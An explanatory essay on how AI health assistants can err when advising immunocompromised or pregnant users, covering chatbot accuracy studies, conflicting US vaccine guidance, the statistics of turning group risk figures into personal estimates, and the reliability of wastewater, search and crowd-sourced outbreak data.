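In one case, a model failed to recognise that pregnancy rules out a live vaccine. Almost half of the sampled errors were overgeneralisations, the same mistake an assistant makes when it gives a higher-risk user advice meant for the general public. The researchers point out that the multiple-choice format may exaggerate this problem, because a broad option can look like the safest choice.

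The study also found that asking models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy, but not in every language. Most of the drop was in Spanish, where accuracy fell from 90.3% with a plain prompt to 70.6%. In English, it rose slightly, from 85.0% to 86.1%. The researchers ran their tests in October 2024 and July 2025, and today's models would almost certainly score higher, so the types of error are probably a better guide to current risks than the percentages.

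Newer models still make mistakes of this kind about food. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots in May, including ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 and Gemini running Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. Five raters with clinical nutrition training judged the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Every chatbot gave some potentially harmful answers, and advice for vulnerable stages of life and for people with chronic disease was a recurring problem. The study didn't test Listeria advice, and the chatbots had no information about the user beyond the question.

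There is less evidence about people with weak immune systems. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Providing Information on Pediatric Inborn Errors of Immunity* (Taşkırdı, Şenbaykal Yiğit et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT on 20 common questions about children born with immune disorders. Three specialists gave the answers a median quality score of 4 out of 5. They suspected factual problems in four answers and agreed on safety concerns in three. None of the 20 answers included advice to consult a professional. With so few questions, the true rate of safety concerns could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The study also used an old model, and a child with an inherited disorder needs different advice from an adult with a transplant.

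Chen and colleagues suggest having the model retrieve current local guidelines, then using ordinary software to enforce the strictest rules. This would work well for live vaccines. A program can store a list of live vaccines and a list of drugs that rule them out, then block any answer that recommends a live vaccine to someone taking one of those drugs. It could still miss a past rituximab infusion that isn't on the person's medication list.

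### What an assistant should not do alone

Travel advice brings most of these difficulties together. If the concertgoer plans a holiday in a country with yellow fever, the usual vaccine is live and unsafe for her. Qasim and Simpson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Pre-Travel Health Consultations*, reviewed the evidence on AI advice before travel and listed tasks that AI must not perform alone:

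- deciding whether someone can have a live vaccine
- choosing drugs to prevent malaria
- clearing an immunocompromised person to travel
- advising on drug interactions
- reassuring someone about travel to an outbreak area

They do support using AI under a clinician's supervision to educate travellers, collect their medical history and retrieve guidelines. Their restrictions rest mainly on a lack of evidence that AI can do the other tasks safely. The review included only 11 sources, and only one involved real patients. In that study, 26 travellers used a GPT-4 assistant at a clinic in Singapore. The travellers and doctors liked it, but nobody measured whether the advice was right or whether the travellers stayed well. One reviewer screened all the sources, and the planned searches of several databases never took place, so the review may have missed studies.

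Supervision also requires seeing a clinician, which many travellers never do because of the cost, the time or a belief that their risk is low, as Qasim and Simpson acknowledge. An assistant can help them without clearing anyone to travel. It could tell the concertgoer, "The yellow fever vaccine is live, and your transplant drugs probably rule it out. Speak to your transplant team before you book." A mistaken warning would lead her to make an unnecessary phone call, but she could die if the assistant wrongly told her that the vaccine was safe. An assistant can therefore reasonably warn on weaker evidence than it would need to reassure.

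### When authorities disagree

Since 2025, the United States has had no single official rule on COVID-19 vaccines for an assistant to look up. For over 60 years, CDC had relied on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that reviewed the evidence and voted on recommendations. In June 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members and began appointing new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) lists the changes up to July 2026, and CDC's September page gives the latest position.

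| Date | Federal position on COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | CDC stops recommending them for all children, leaving the choice to families and clinicians, and gives no guidance for pregnant women |
| September 2025 | The new committee votes to make vaccination an individual decision for adults too, and CDC later adopts this |
| March 2026 | A federal court suspends the new members' appointments and all committee votes after 11 June 2025 |
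| September 2026 | CDC recommends the 2026–27 vaccine for all adults and for children with moderately or severely weakened immune systems |

Careful readers could disagree about which rule applied. The American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), a statement from a coalition of medical societies, described the March order as overturning the May 2025 change. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the May change remained in effect, and CDC's current advice on children fits that reading. According to ARY News' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo*, a former CDC official told Reuters after the order that people could argue either way about whether the government still recommended the vaccines. The vaccines were on the official schedule, but the earlier recommendation had been for the previous season's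 vaccine.

News reports also went out of date quickly. Kee (2026), in *As COVID rises in over half of US*, reported on 17 September that CDC had made no official recommendation for the new season, but that several medical societies had, including IDSA and the national bodies for paediatricians and obstetricians. CDC published its advice six days later, so an assistant that relied on her article in October would have been wrong about the federal position.

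As of December 2026, CDC's September page appears to be the current federal advice, and it agrees with IDSA that an adult transplant recipient should have the vaccine. The advice could change again. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reported that a government lawyer asked an appeals court in October to lift the block on appointments so that Kennedy could re-form the committee. At the same hearing, one judge said he couldn't tell what authority the lower court's order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

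Pregnancy is a harder case. CDC now recommends the vaccine for all adults, but the Congressional Research Service interprets the change that left pregnant women without guidance as still in effect. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists kept recommending vaccination in pregnancy after that change. An assistant could answer a pregnant woman in three ways.

The assistant could follow current government guidance. Public agencies answer to elected politicians and the courts, and a company that lets its assistant overrule them for millions of users claims a great deal of authority. But the assistant's advice would then have been unstable. In the winter of 2025–26, it would have stopped recommending the vaccine to the transplant recipient and told her to discuss it with a clinician. A few months later it would have reversed itself, although her immune system hadn't changed.

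An AI assistant could follow the relevant specialist society. The Infectious Diseases Society of America has a guideline for immunocompromised patients, and doctors who treat a condition are likely to notice exceptions that a general agency overlooks. However, societies can have professional or financial interests, and a pregnant transplant recipient falls under more than one society. The societies' advice also doesn't determine who pays for a vaccine. In the *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the government's lawyers explained that federal law requires private insurers and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, to cover the vaccines that the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends.

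The assistant could also present both positions with reasons, which is the most honest response when the conflict is real. It should begin with the advice that has better evidence for someone in the user's position, then briefly explain the disagreement, because two opposing recommendations with no indication of which is better supported could leave the user more confused. It might tell the pregnant woman, "Obstetricians recommend this vaccine in pregnancy. Federal advice on pregnancy has been unclear since 2025, so check that your insurance will pay."

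The government and the specialists now give the concertgoer the same advice, so she doesn't need the history of the dispute, but she may still need the warning about cost. ARY News reported that AHIP, the insurers' trade body, had pledged to cover all vaccines the committee recommended as of 1 September 2025, but only until the end of 2026. If she is booking a dose for January 2027, the assistant should suggest she check the price first.

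## Estimating one person's risk from group averages

Official advice tells a transplant recipient which flu vaccine to have, but no agency publishes a rule about one concert on one Saturday. To help her decide, an assistant needs an estimate of her risk, and it has to build that estimate from studies of other people. The basic calculation is:

personal risk = chance of infection × chance of severe illness once infected × relative risk for the person's group

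The earlier figure of 1 in 1,000 was her chance of a hospital stay. She may care more about a rarer outcome, an illness that puts her in intensive care or kills her. Suppose 0.2% of infected people become that ill, and the risk is ten times as high for kidney transplant recipients. Her chance of infection at the concert is still 1%.

- average attendee: 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000
- transplant recipient: 0.01 × 0.002 × 10 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000

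A real relative risk would be uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 5 to 20, her risk is between 1 and 4 in 10,000. The chance of infection may be even harder to estimate. If it could also be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, her risk is between 0.3 and 12 in 10,000, a fortyfold range. Local data on circulating viruses can narrow the chance of infection, but the other two numbers have to come from the records of past patients.

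The invented numbers are fairly close to real ones. Among people in England with a recorded infection in 2022, 1.1% of those who were immunocompromised died of COVID-19, compared with 0.2% of the rest, according to *COVID-19 Mortality Among Immunocompromised Individuals is Consistently High Compared with Non-Immunocompromised Individuals*. *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission in adults* (Hippisley-Cox, Khunti and colleagues, 2023) followed 1.3 million English adults who tested positive between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the 1,123 kidney transplant recipients among them, 251 went into hospital with COVID-19 and 26 died, which were about 15 times and 8 times the rates in the whole group. Both studies missed untested infections, and people have since built up more immunity, so the absolute risks are probably lower today.

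### When the numbers can be multiplied

Multiplying the chance of infection by the chance of severe illness is always valid if the second number describes people who have caught the virus. But many published figures are hospital stays per 1,000 people per year, including people who were never exposed to the virus. A relative risk based on these figures mixes how vulnerable a group is with how often it is exposed. Suppose transplant recipients avoid crowds and catch the virus half as often as other people, but are ten times as likely to become severely ill when they do. Their relative risk based on such figures would be only five (0.5 × 10). An assistant that used five in the formula would estimate the concertgoer's risk at half its true value, because in the hall she is as exposed as everyone else.

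The baseline also has to come from people of about the same age, because researchers usually adjust a relative risk for age, comparing a transplant recipient with someone of the same age who has no transplant. *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality* (Clift, Coupland and colleagues, 2020) covered 6.1 million adults in England during the first wave of COVID-19. About 0.07% of them died of it, but only 0.005% of those in their forties did, a fourteenfold difference. Multiplying an age-adjusted ratio by the average for all adults would therefore greatly overestimate the risk for a woman of 46. The 0.2% in the concert arithmetic has to describe people of about her age, although their real chance of dying from COVID-19 is probably much lower.

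Many papers report an odds ratio instead of a relative risk. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. To apply an odds ratio, an assistant has to turn the baseline risk into odds, multiply, and turn the result back into a risk. In one line:

personal risk = (odds ratio × baseline) / (1 − baseline + odds ratio × baseline)

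| Baseline risk | Multiplied by a relative risk of 10 | With an odds ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 1.96% |
| 5% | 50% | 34% |
| 20% | 200% | 71% |

The two methods give nearly the same answer only when the outcome is rare. An impossible result, such as a risk of 200%, is a sign that someone has used an odds ratio as a relative risk, or applied a relative risk to people far sicker than those in the original study. MAGICapp's *How do we calculate absolute risks in the app?* sets out both calculations for people who write clinical guidelines.

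Some studies can supply only an odds ratio. A case-control study, for example, starts with people who are already ill and compares them with people who are not, so it can't show how common the illness is. *Converting an odds ratio to a range of plausible relative risks* suggests trying several plausible baseline risks for such studies, which produces a range of relative risks. An assistant could do the same and report the range.

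Multiplying several ratios together also assumes that each factor has the same effect whatever the others are. This is probably false for vaccination. Parker, Hartney and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with severe COVID-19 in immunocompromised subgroups in England*, followed about 500,000 immunocompromised adults through each of several waves. In the winter of 2023–24, severe COVID-19 was 32% to 36% less common in most groups among people who had had a vaccine dose in the previous 12 weeks than among those who had gone at least six months without one. Among transplant recipients, it was only 12% less common. An assistant that used the figure from the other groups would estimate that a recent dose cuts the concertgoer's risk from 2 to about 1.3 in 10,000. With the transplant figure, the estimate would be about 1.8, and that figure is so imprecise that the dose may have made no difference.

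### Choosing the comparison group

The concertgoer can be grouped with women in their forties, transplant recipients, kidney recipients, patients on three immunosuppressants or people two years past surgery, and each group has its own rate of severe illness. Philosophers and statisticians call the choice between them the reference class problem, which the English logician John Venn described in 1866. *Personalized evidence based medicine* presents narrowing the reference class as the central goal of personalised medicine.

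The group that resembles her most closely usually has the least data. The 26 deaths among 1,123 infected kidney recipients give a rate of 2.3%, with a margin of error from about 1.6% to 3.4%. Suppose one in 20 of those patients was a woman in her forties about two years after her transplant. That leaves 56 women and perhaps one death, a rate of 1.8%, but with so few people the underlying rate could be from about 0.3% to 9%.

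A common compromise is to pull the small group's rate towards the rate of the larger group that contains it. The rate in a small group of n people gets a weight of n / (n + k), where k is large if similar groups usually have similar rates. If three of the 56 women had died (5.4%) and k were 500, the weight would be about 0.1, and the estimate would be 0.1 × 5.4% + 0.9 × 2.3% = 2.6%. The estimate stays close to the larger group's 2.3% because three deaths in such a small group are only weak evidence that these women are at unusually high risk.

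Regression models instead estimate the effect of age from everybody in the data and the effect of a transplant from all the recipients, then combine the two. This produces a risk estimate for the concertgoer even if nobody in the data matches her, but it again assumes that the effects combine in the same way for her as for other people.

### What the "immunocompromised" average hides

The label "immunocompromised" covers people with very different rates of severe COVID-19. Parker and colleagues found 6.5 severe cases per 1,000 person-years during the winter of 2023–24 among people taking immunosuppressive medication, and 29.6 among people who had recently had radiotherapy or chemotherapy. (A person-year is one person followed for one year.) These rates are unadjusted, so part of the gap may reflect differences in age and other illnesses.

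Adjusted figures vary widely too. *Individuals on Immunosuppressive or Immunomodulatory Therapies Remain at Increased Risk of COVID-19* (Dube, Carty and colleagues, 2025) compared hospital admissions in England in the first half of 2023, adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses. The figures below are for people who had received at least four vaccine doses, and give their admission rate as a multiple of the rate for people with normal immunity.

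| Condition | All patients | Patients on active treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Solid tumour | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Blood cancer | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Immune deficiency caused by another illness or a drug | 2.5 | 3.6 |

An assistant that used the average for blood cancer would estimate the relative risk of a patient in the middle of treatment at about a third of the correct figure. Many of the researchers work for AstraZeneca, which develops drugs to protect immunocompromised people and so has an interest in high estimates. That interest doesn't readily explain why treated patients fare so much worse than untreated ones in the same data.

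"Transplant" is also a broad label. In *Comparison of COVID-19 Hospitalization and Death Between Solid Organ Transplant Recipients*, which covers Canada from 2020 to 2022, the rate of hospital admission or death was 3.75 times that of the general population for liver recipients, 6.06 times for kidney recipients and 8.57 times for lung recipients. The ratio also depends on the outcome and the method. Parker and colleagues cite a pooled odds ratio of 2.1 for death among transplant recipients, while Hippisley-Cox and colleagues estimate an adjusted ratio of 6.1 for men with a kidney transplant. With a ratio of 2.1, the concertgoer's risk would be about 4 in 100,000, so the range of 5 to 20 may be too narrow.

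A high relative risk also doesn't mean that someone is among the people most likely to die. In December 2021, England's health service listed patients for new COVID-19 treatments according to their medical conditions. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues compared 3,600 people on that list with the 3,600 people at highest risk of death according to their own model, which also used age. The people on the official list had an average age of 55 and accounted for 95 of the 461 deaths in the test data, while the model's highest-risk group had an average age of 85 and accounted for 333. All 113 kidney transplant recipients in the data were on the official list, but only 17 were in the model's highest-risk group. People on the official list were more likely to receive the drugs, but only 14% of them did, which is too few to explain the difference in deaths.

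### Calibration

A risk estimate is useful to one person only if the numbers mean what they appear to mean. Of 1,000 people to whom a model gives a 2% risk, about 20 should become severely ill. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a paper on design principles for health AI, points out that clinicians can't set sensible thresholds for action if predicted risks are systematically too high or too low. Researchers can check this agreement, called calibration, in several ways:

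- Overall, they divide the number of events that happened by the number the model predicted. A result of 1 is perfect, and a result below 1 means that the model predicted too many.
- By risk level, they sort people into bands of predicted risk and compare prediction with outcome in each band. The average gap, weighted by the number of people in each band, is the expected calibration error.
- Within subgroups, they repeat these checks for transplant recipients, pregnant women, people over 80 and so on.

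Calibration is separate from the ability to rank people by risk, which statisticians call discrimination. A model that estimated everyone's risk at twice its true value would be poorly calibrated but would still rank people correctly.

A model can also pass the first two checks and still be badly wrong for transplant recipients. Suppose 100,000 people catch a virus, and 1,000 of them are transplant recipients. Severe illness follows 2% of infections in transplant recipients and 0.2% of infections in everyone else. A model that has no information about transplants assigns everyone the overall average risk, 0.218%.

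| | People | Predicted severe cases | Actual severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transplant | 99,000 | 216 | 198 |
| Transplant | 1,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 100,000 | 218 | 218 |

The overall ratio is exactly 1. The model gives everyone the same risk, which exactly matches the observed average, so the expected calibration error is zero. But its estimate for transplant recipients is about nine times too low. It would estimate the woman's risk at the concert as about 2 in 100,000 instead of 2 in 10,000.

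More detailed models can fail in the same way. Suppose a model estimates a 2% risk of severe illness for each of 1,000 elderly people and 1,000 transplant recipients, and 10 of the elderly people and 30 of the recipients become severely ill. The predicted total of 40 cases is correct, but the 2% estimate is twice the actual rate for the elderly people and two-thirds of the actual rate for the recipients.

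*Before the Clinic* describes methods that correct a trained model's probabilities using data held back from training. If developers fit the correction to the whole population, errors within small groups can remain. In the example of 100,000 infections, the correction would change nothing because the population total is already right.

### How QCovid performed

QCovid, the best-known attempt to give individuals a number for COVID-19, shows how these problems arise in practice. England's chief medical officer commissioned it in 2020. Clift and colleagues built it from the general practice records of the 6.1 million adults and tested it on another 2.2 million. It uses age, ethnicity, body mass index, the deprivation of the person's neighbourhood, and a long list of illnesses and treatments. In simplified form, its calculation is:

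risk = 1 − S^h

The formula 1 − S^h estimates a person's risk of an outcome over a given period. S is the share of people in a reference group who avoid the outcome over that period, and h is the product of the person's hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares how fast events happen in two groups and is close to the relative risk when events are rare. If S is 0.998 and h is 10, the person's risk is 1 − 0.998^10 = 1.98%. Multiplying the reference group's 0.2% risk by 10 gives almost the same result, 2%, but with larger numbers multiplication can give a risk above 100%, which this formula never does.

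In two worked examples from its web calculator, the person with the higher relative risk had the lower absolute risk. A 55-year-old Black African man with type 2 diabetes had a 1 in 913 chance of catching COVID-19 and dying within about three months, about 11 times the risk of a white man his age with no risk factors. A 30-year-old white woman with Down's syndrome and severe obesity had a 1 in 4,184 chance, about 60 times the risk of a white woman her age with no risk factors.

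QCovid ranked people by risk very well. The 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for 76% of deaths, and the top 20% for 94%. When Clift and colleagues compared someone who died with someone who died later or survived, the person who died first had the higher predicted risk about 93% of the time. However, much of this accuracy came from differences in age, and the ranking was less accurate among people of similar age, which is the comparison that matters to a woman of 46.

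QCovid's predictions closely matched outcomes in the first wave, though it slightly underestimated deaths in the highest-risk band. In May and June 2020, its death predictions for people at high risk no longer matched outcomes, and the researchers had to reset the baseline. The model did not account for the local infection rate or for how far a person kept away from others. Clift and colleagues also warn that it may understate the danger to people whom the government had told to stay at home, because staying at home protected them. Those people included transplant recipients. Only 15 of the 3,374 kidney recipients in the data died, so the estimate for them was based on few deaths. The government still found QCovid useful for planning, and in February 2021 used it to add 1.5 million people to England's list of patients who should shield from the virus.

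Later versions took account of vaccination and performed differently in Wales and Scotland. *An external validation of the QCOVID3 risk prediction algorithm* tested QCovid 3 on 1.66 million vaccinated adults in Wales and found good calibration. Kerr, Millington and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of the QCovid 2 and 3 risk prediction algorithms*, tested versions 2 and 3 on 465,058 adults in Scotland over almost the same months. The models again ranked people well, but they predicted about four times as many hospital admissions and deaths as occurred (observed-to-predicted ratios of 0.24 and 0.26). Among vaccinated Scots, they predicted nearly eight times as many deaths as occurred.

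Kerr and colleagues concluded that the models would have been appropriate for use in Scotland. That conclusion is reasonable for deciding whom to vaccinate first, which only requires ranking people correctly by risk, but much less so for telling a person her own chance of dying.

The Scottish researchers also lacked reliable data on organ transplants, so they entered "none" for everybody. If a transplant multiplies the risk of death by six, this omission alone would reduce a recipient's estimate to a sixth of her true risk. But the model also made everyone's estimate about four times too high, so hers would come out at about two-thirds of her true risk. Kerr and colleagues then scaled all the predictions down to match the Scottish totals. This improved the estimates for most people, but it would reduce the transplant recipient's to a sixth of her true risk by removing the overestimate that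 had partly offset the omission.

QCovid 4, built by Hippisley-Cox and colleagues, predicts what happens after a positive test. It covers the last two terms of the personal-risk formula and leaves the chance of infection separate, which suits the concert question better. In the test data, its predicted risks were very close to the observed rates overall. When the researchers applied QCovid 2 to the same omicron infections, it still ranked people well but greatly overestimated their risk, because vaccines, past infections and a new variant had changed the baseline.

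Even so, that study is not enough to confirm that QCovid 4 is accurate for kidney transplant recipients. The published calibration checks cover age, ethnic group and region, and show some errors within subgroups. The test data included only 113 kidney recipients. At a death rate of 2.3%, we would expect about 2.6 deaths among them, and any number from zero to six would be unsurprising. A model that estimated their risk at half or double the true level could easily have passed. QCovid 4's data also end in June 2022, and it doesn't cover influenza, so an assistant would have to treat its output for this January as a rough guide.

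### Asking a language model for the number

An assistant could skip the calculator and have its language model state a probability, but that number may not describe the person's risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of getting a probability from a model that is choosing between diagnoses. One reads off the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer as it generates text, and the other prompts it to list its best guesses with a percentage for each. Both measure the model's confidence that a diagnosis is correct. A model could be well calibrated in that sense and still estimate poorly how many kidney recipients become severely ill after catching influenza.

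Other researchers train language models on medical notes to predict patient outcomes. *CURA* (2026) reviews this work and finds that the vast majority of studies focus on ranking patients and pay little attention to calibration. It proposes a training method that compares a model's uncertainty with its actual errors and with the outcomes of similar patients. The method requires full access to the model's internals, so a hospital could use it on its own system, but a company building a health app on another company's chatbot generally could not.

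*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026) tested how well models explain a likelihood in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 had a calibration score of 0.96, two versions of Qwen3 scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the other models were generally miscalibrated. No model scored above 0.40 at conveying how uncertain an estimate was, and one scored 0.07. Most models' results also varied with the subject. So even the best model, which could express a likelihood accurately, was poor at conveying the difference between "2 in 10,000" and "probably between 1 and 4 in 10,000". Models released since July may do better.

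None of these results shows whether a chatbot's own estimate of a transplant recipient's risk would be accurate. Testing the estimate directly for a single concert would be very hard, because at a risk of 2 in 10,000, researchers would have to follow 100,000 concert visits by people like her to see about 20 severe cases. They can test the parts of the estimate more easily, by comparing the predicted chance of infection with infection surveys and the predicted severity with hospital records.

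For now, it is safer for the language model to collect the facts, find a published rate or risk model that fits them, and leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. The assistant can then show where each number came from, so that the woman or her doctor can notice if it used a figure that doesn't apply to her, such as a baseline for 80-year-olds or a relative risk for liver transplant recipients. If the model produces a percentage from its training alone, they have no sources to check.

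### Whether she has one true risk

Suppose researchers had perfect records of a million infected kidney transplant recipients, and 2% of them became severely ill. The margin of error would be tiny, but 2% might still not be the best estimate of the concertgoer's risk if infected.

Suppose half of transplant recipients are under 50, and severe illness follows 1% of infections in this younger group and 3% in the older group. For a woman under 50, a model that uses only her transplant status estimates a 2% risk, and one that also uses her age estimates 1%. Suppose also that a tenth of the younger recipients have recently been treated for rejection, and that their risk is 5.5%, while the risk for the rest is 0.5%. The average for younger recipients is still 1% (0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5%), but a model that also uses recent rejection treatment would estimate her risk at either 5.5% or 0.5%. All three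 models are perfectly calibrated because each estimate matches the average risk in the group it describes.

Some statisticians and philosophers conclude that a person's risk depends on which facts are included, so she has no single risk. Others think her body has a real tendency to become severely ill from a given exposure, whether or not anyone can measure it. A strict determinist would put the true figure at either 0 or 100%. Data can't settle the matter, because she will go to this concert once at most, and nobody can infer a probability of 2 in 10,000 from a single outcome.

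An assistant doesn't have to take a side, but it shouldn't present 2 in 10,000 as a fact about her, like her age. It can say that roughly 2 in 10,000 kidney recipients who went to such a concert would become severely ill afterward, and list the facts it used to choose that group. The range of 1 to 4 in 10,000 reflects uncertainty about the group's rate. Studying more patients would narrow the range but wouldn't show whether she belongs in a different group. In the example with rejection treatment, the answer to one question would change her estimate elevenfold, more than another million patient records could.

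## Using noisy local and crowd data

The concertgoer's estimated risk of severe illness, 2 in 10,000, assumes that anyone in the hall has a 1% chance of catching a virus that evening, which is the average for the whole winter. An assistant could give her a better estimate if it could tell whether the virus is spreading more than usual this week, but official case counts often arrive too late for a decision about Saturday. Sewage tests, volunteers' symptom reports, food-poisoning complaints, internet searches and home sensors can be faster, although each sometimes misses outbreaks or raises false alarms.

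### Updating the concert estimate

Suppose the chance of infection at the concert is 2.5% during a surge and 0.5% in a normal week, and one winter week in four is a surge. The average is then 1% (0.25 × 2.5% + 0.75 × 0.5%). Now suppose a warning signal appears in 90% of surge weeks and 10% of normal weeks, and it has appeared this week. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that this is a surge:

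(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 75%

Her chance of infection rises to 2.0% (0.75 × 2.5% + 0.25 × 0.5%), and her risk of severe illness doubles to 4 in 10,000. A less reliable signal might also appear in 90% of surges, but in 45% of normal weeks.

| | Chance of a surge | Chance of infection | Her risk of severe illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking any signal | 25% | 1.0% | 2 in 10,000 |
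| Good signal appears | 75% | 2.0% | 4 in 10,000 |
| Good signal doesn't appear | 4% | 0.6% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Poor signal appears | 40% | 1.3% | 2.6 in 10,000 |
| Poor signal doesn't appear | 6% | 0.6% | 1.2 in 10,000 |

Both signals detect the same share of surges, so a company could make them look equally good by advertising only the surges they caught. An assistant also needs to know how often a signal appears when there is no surge. If it knows only that this false alarm rate is between 10% and 45%, it can calculate her risk at both ends of that range and tell her that it is between 2.6 and 4 in 10,000.

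The calculation goes wrong if the assistant counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a television report about flu causes a rise in both searches and symptom reports. An assistant that treated these as two independent good signals would put the chance of a surge at 96%, even though the second signal added no new information.

### Wastewater

People infected with a respiratory virus shed some of it into the sewers, whether or not they feel ill or see a doctor. Laboratories can measure the virus in sewage, and news coverage can't inflate the result. Wastewater is therefore probably the best of these sources for the concert question, if someone is testing the sewage where she lives.

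*Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US network grew from 295 sites covering about 12% of the population to more than 1,800 covering about 45%. The typical site reported two samples a week, and results took a median of seven days to reach CDC. The network has since shrunk. The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) put it at about 1,300 sites in June, though the two counts may use different definitions. In May, the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported that the network's funding would run out unless Congress provided more.

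The programme was still running in October, when CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) announced a new testing contract and a brief gap in data from about 200 sites. CDC publishes each week's data on the following Friday. If the concertgoer lives in the United States, the newest figures will come from sewage collected one to two weeks before the concert, and CDC may still revise them.

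Coverage is worst outside cities. More than one in five US households use septic tanks, which the network doesn't test, according to Axios' *Funding crunch threatens a key virus-fighting tool* (2024). An assistant must not treat missing data as evidence of lower risk. In the concert example, her risk falls from 2 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000 when someone looks for the signal and doesn't find it, but it doesn't change when nobody has looked.

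The published categories can also mislead because CDC has moved the boundaries between its five levels of viral activity, which range from "very low" to "very high". Lohr's *CDC Wastewater Viral Activity Level Maps* compares the COVID-19 boundaries for December 2024 and August 2026. A value of 6 was "high" under the earlier set and "moderate" under the later one. A 6 may also represent different amounts of virus in the two years, since CDC reviews its statistical methods every year, according to its *Using the Wastewater Viral Activity Level*.

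Wastewater monitoring networks can rate the same weeks differently. Ladyzhets (2026), in *National COVID-19 trends, August 25*, reported that WastewaterSCAN, a project led by Stanford and Emory universities, rated national COVID-19 levels "high" while CDC rated them "very low". An assistant that treated "high" as a surge would have given opposite advice depending on which site it read. It would do better to compare this week's figure with earlier weeks from the same network, using the same method. Even then, it can't determine the chance of infection from wastewater levels alone. CDC's *About Wastewater Data* (2026) notes that estimating the number of sick people would require data on how much virus people shed during an infection, which varies with the strain and the severity of the illness.

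### Internet searches

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was the most famous attempt to track disease through searches. Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They compared 50 million common searches with CDC's records of doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 searches that fitted best. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures on data they had held back. Google's estimates were ready in about a day, compared with one to two weeks for CDC's.

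Google Flu Trends badly underestimated the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google revised it, but in the winter of 2012–13 it predicted more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that CDC recorded. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google had chosen from 50 million searches to match only 1,152 data points, so some searches were bound to fit by chance, or because they were popular in winter for other reasons, such as the high-school basketball season. Google also kept changing its search engine in ways that altered what people typed, and news about flu probably led healthy people to search for symptoms.

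Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, but the searches did contain some useful information. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple forecast from the CDC's older figures had a smaller average error than Google Flu Trends (0.311 against 0.486), and that combining the two reduced the error to 0.232. An assistant can therefore use searches to update an official figure that is two weeks old, as long as somebody keeps checking the searches against new official figures.

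### Symptom reports from volunteers

Some health apps ask volunteers to record how they feel. The largest, Britain's COVID Symptom Study, had unusually good data. *Detecting COVID-19 infection hotspots in England using large-scale self-reported data from a mobile application* (Varsavsky et al., 2021) used reports from 2.9 million people between March and September 2020. The project also offered swab tests to some users who had just become ill, so the researchers could estimate how many people with a given set of symptoms had COVID-19. On 28 September, the method identified 15 of the 20 areas of England with the highest rates in official testing.

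That is a good result, but a resident of one of the other five areas would have received false reassurance. Official testing was also an imperfect standard because tests were harder to get in some places than others. The app may have been right about some areas where the two disagreed.

Most symptom-tracking projects are far smaller and have no swab tests. People may join because they have just fallen ill, or open the app only on bad days, and both make illness look more common than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by prompting everyone weekly and counting only people who report regularly, whether they are ill or well. People who never join may be older, poorer or less interested in health, and researchers can't easily correct for their absence. Symptom reports also can't distinguish one respiratory virus from another, which matters a lot to someone tracking COVID-19 but less to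 the concertgoer, who wants to avoid all of them.

### Food-poisoning complaints

Restaurant reviews can reveal outbreaks that nobody has reported to a health department. *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases of Foodborne Illness* (Harrison et al., 2014) describes a test of this in New York City. Over nine months, software scanned about 294,000 Yelp reviews and picked out 893 for an epidemiologist to read, of which 499 described a likely case of food poisoning. Only about 3% of the recent cases had reached the city's complaint line. Investigators interviewed 27 reviewers and found three previously unknown outbreaks, which had made 16 people ill. Inspectors then found food-handling violations at all three restaurants.

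The city found three outbreaks it would otherwise have missed, but it needed trained staff to pick them out from hundreds of complaints. A diner reading a single complaint usually doesn't have that expertise to draw on. The complaint may also name the wrong restaurant, because people tend to blame their last meal even though many infections take days to cause symptoms. In *Machine-learned epidemiology*, Sadilek and colleagues (2018) combined searches about symptoms with phone location records and found that in 38% of cases the likely source was not the last restaurant the person had visited.

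One bad meal can also produce several complaints if each member of a family posts on two websites. Official notices can add to the duplication. *Cyclospora Outbreak Affects 30 in Ongoing Investigation*, an entry on the complaint site IWasPoisoned, presents a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the same format as a user's report, so a program counting entries could treat the agency's summary of 30 illnesses as a new complaint.

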